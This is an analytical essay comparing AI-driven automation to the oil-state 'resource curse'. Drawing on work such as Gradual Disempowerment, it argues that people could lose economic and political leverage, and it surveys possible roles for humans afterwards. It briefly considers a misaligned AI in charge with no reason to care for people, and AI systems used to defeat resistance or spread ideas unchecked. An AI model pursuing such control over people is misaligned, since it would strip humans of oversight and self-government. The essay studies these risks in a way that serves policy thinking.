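Norway's government shares its oil income for a different reason. The country had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and a critical press, when it discovered oil. Its national oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

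Norway is the most encouraging case, but it does not show what would happen if a state stopped needing its people, because Norway still needs its nurses, teachers and taxpayers. Oil supplies about 30% of its government's revenue, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia.

### Every state a petrostate

Drago and Laine call the equivalent problem with AI the intelligence curse. They think states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten the powerful by voting or rebelling. If AI did the work, people would bring in much less money, and if it also did the policing and fighting, a rebellion would have little chance of succeeding. Binder, who estimated how quickly robots could take over production, also concludes that "full automation could make every state a petrostate."

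Drago and Laine argue that it would be hard to find someone to fund schools even if parents always want human teachers, as some people say, because educating workers would no longer bring the state any return. That seems right for a state that cares only about revenue. Parents could still pay a teacher themselves, but they would need a source of income other than work.

AI could also be worse than oil because it doesn't run out. Rulers of oil states know their wells may not pay for ever, which gives them a reason to invest in other industries and in the people who would work in them. Saudi Arabia has tried to improve its treatment of women while doing this. A government living on AI profits would not have that reason.

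*When The Future Doesn't Need Us* argues that people could lose their power even if everyone kept a job. It suggests that a group has a say in politics if its members can act together and can either fight or stop doing vital work. Medieval peasants grew all the food but could rarely act together, because they were scattered and mostly illiterate. Modern workers can act together, and although services make up about 80% of the French economy, truck drivers and dock workers can still paralyse the country. Office workers benefit from the power this gives people in general. If AI drove the trucks, a strike by people in less vital jobs, such as podcasters and fitness instructors, would change very little.

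This is a serious problem for the hope that people will live by doing work that others want from a human. Such jobs may pay well, but they don't give anyone a way to stop the power stations. The essay notes one drawback of the argument. It is hard to prove wrong, because it allows democracies to look perfectly healthy until machines take over the last vital jobs.

### Guards and foreign workers

Oil rulers still depend on many people. They need soldiers who won't turn on them, and Ross lists spending to keep the army loyal among the possible reasons that oil prolongs dictatorships. They also need workers, and the Gulf states bring in foreigners to do much of the work.

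In Qatar, foreigners greatly outnumber citizens. Citizens live comfortably, although the economy could manage without most of their labour. Foreign workers do most of the work but have far fewer rights, and the state can send them home and recruit others. So being needed doesn't protect people much if they are easy to replace. People can also live well without being needed if their ruler fears them or thinks of them as his own.

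AI could replace the soldiers as well as the workers. In the school example, the ruler would gain by closing the schools as long as automated police kept the added risk of revolt below 8 percentage points. Drago and Laine doubt that people could follow Oman's path under AI, because surveillance would reveal most plots early, cheap drones could defeat an uprising, and a ruler who had made concessions could take them back.

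Other differences from oil are more hopeful. Binder thinks machines could give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American within about a decade of full automation. A ruler could then be generous while giving up a much smaller share of the country's wealth than an oil ruler would. Today's democracies would also already have elections and courts when AI's profits arrived, as Norway did with oil.

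But these rulers are all human. Even a dictator usually has relatives, wants some people to admire him and may take pride in his country. A misaligned AI in charge might have none of these reasons to treat people well.

### Losing influence without an attack

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone seizing it. In its scenario, each AI may do what its users ask, but companies, governments and audiences keep choosing AI over people because it is better or cheaper, and those who refuse fall behind. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well mostly because they couldn't run without them.

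People decide what companies make by spending their wages. Consumer spending is about 70% of American output. Suppose people spend 70 out of a total of 100, and AI then raises the total to 2,000 while people, living on dividends and benefits, spend 140. If prices stay the same, they can buy twice as much as before, but their share of spending has fallen from 70% to 7%, and most companies now serve someone else. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If AI companies then bid up land and energy until the things people buy cost three times as much, 140 buys less than 70 used to, and people are worse off in absolute terms too.

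Politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing ones mean. Elections would continue, but voters and even ministers would find it hard to follow or change what the government did. Police and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and a government has to take that into account unless machines replace them.

Culture is the least obvious case. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined the communities that believed it tended to disappear with them. AI could keep spreading such an idea. Sydney, the moody personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, is an early and fairly harmless example of AI spreading something by itself. News stories and social media posts about Sydney became training data for later models, and a few lines of instruction could make even another company's model behave like it.

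*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people may not notice a loss of this kind, because culture shapes what they want. If AI gradually changed people's tastes, they would feel that they wanted something new and have no reason to vote or protest against the change. This is possible, but if it were happening, surveys of how people feel couldn't detect it.

The process could begin well before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If the humans in those teams let the assistants' judgments replace their own, important work may stop reflecting what people value even while people still do it.

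Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. If people lose their wages, the state can tax AI and pay everyone an income, but people would then rely on the state for money when it no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that protecting people would then be entirely up to governments, which would have less reason to listen to the public. They admit that nobody has a convincing plan for stopping this.

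### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks that scenarios like this one leave out conflict. Each development makes the next one worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. But people form movements, and they react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Jedlička suggests that fear of advanced AI could cause an upheaval before the AI arrives, just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will.

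Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and explain why AI surveillance might defeat it. But Jedlička is right that they say little about the years before that could happen, when people could still strike and AI companies would still need them. The outcome may depend heavily on what people do in those years.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, is less worried, saying that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, and can redistribute its profits. That will probably be true of the law for some time, but it assumes too much as a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, who expect people to keep their votes while the votes decide less and less.

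A stronger objection is that competition removes human workers and managers but not necessarily human owners. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one run entirely by AI. But if the AI reliably does what its owners want, they can let it run the whole company and still choose what the profits are for. The danger would then be that a few owners hold all the power, or that the AI isn't reliable.

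### What people could still be

If nobody needs people's labour, they could still have other roles in society. Each of these roles depends on someone else's behaviour.

| Role | What it gives people | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Income from AI, land or power stations | Someone who enforces property rights |
| Voter | A say over laws and spending | Officials and security forces that accept the result |
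| Recipient of support | A living without work | Whoever pays continuing to want to |
| Audience | Things made to please them | Someone who cares about their attention or approval |
| Ward | Protection and care | A guardian's goodwill and good judgment |

Owning assets is probably the best of these as long as the law is enforced. At a return of 3%, $300,000 per person would bring in $9,000 a year, and owners don't have to persuade anyone that they deserve it. But a national fund like Norway's belongs to the state, so citizens depend on their votes to get money from it. People who own shares themselves depend on the courts, and most people own very little.

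A president who loses an election leaves partly because soldiers and officials would refuse to help him stay. If machines did those jobs, they could protect voters as well as human soldiers do, or better, provided they were built to refuse illegal orders. Machines that obeyed only the president would let him ignore elections.

Governments can easily grant support and later withdraw it. Drago and Laine worry that a state that taxes AI to pay everyone an income could fall behind one that doesn't. *Position* therefore recommends that governments pass such taxes soon, before they lose the incentive. A law passed early could still be repealed, but by then millions of voters would be living on the payments and would fight to keep them.

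An audience can be valued for different reasons. Mathematicians may value a proof because people will enjoy understanding it. Advertisers want people's attention because people have money, and politicians want it because people have votes. Someone with neither money nor a vote would be worth entertaining only to those who liked them or wanted to keep them quiet. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would become passive consumers of whatever held their attention best.

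A ward is someone in a guardian's care, like a child or an adult who can't manage alone. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* describes a future in which people live under a well-meaning superintelligence as "something like pets". Kulveit and colleagues compare people who have lost all economic influence to cattle, fed and housed by a system they don't understand. Pets and cattle live very different lives, but neither can choose how they live. A human ward is better protected, because a court can remove a bad guardian. Wards of a superintelligence would have that protection only if a court could still overrule it.
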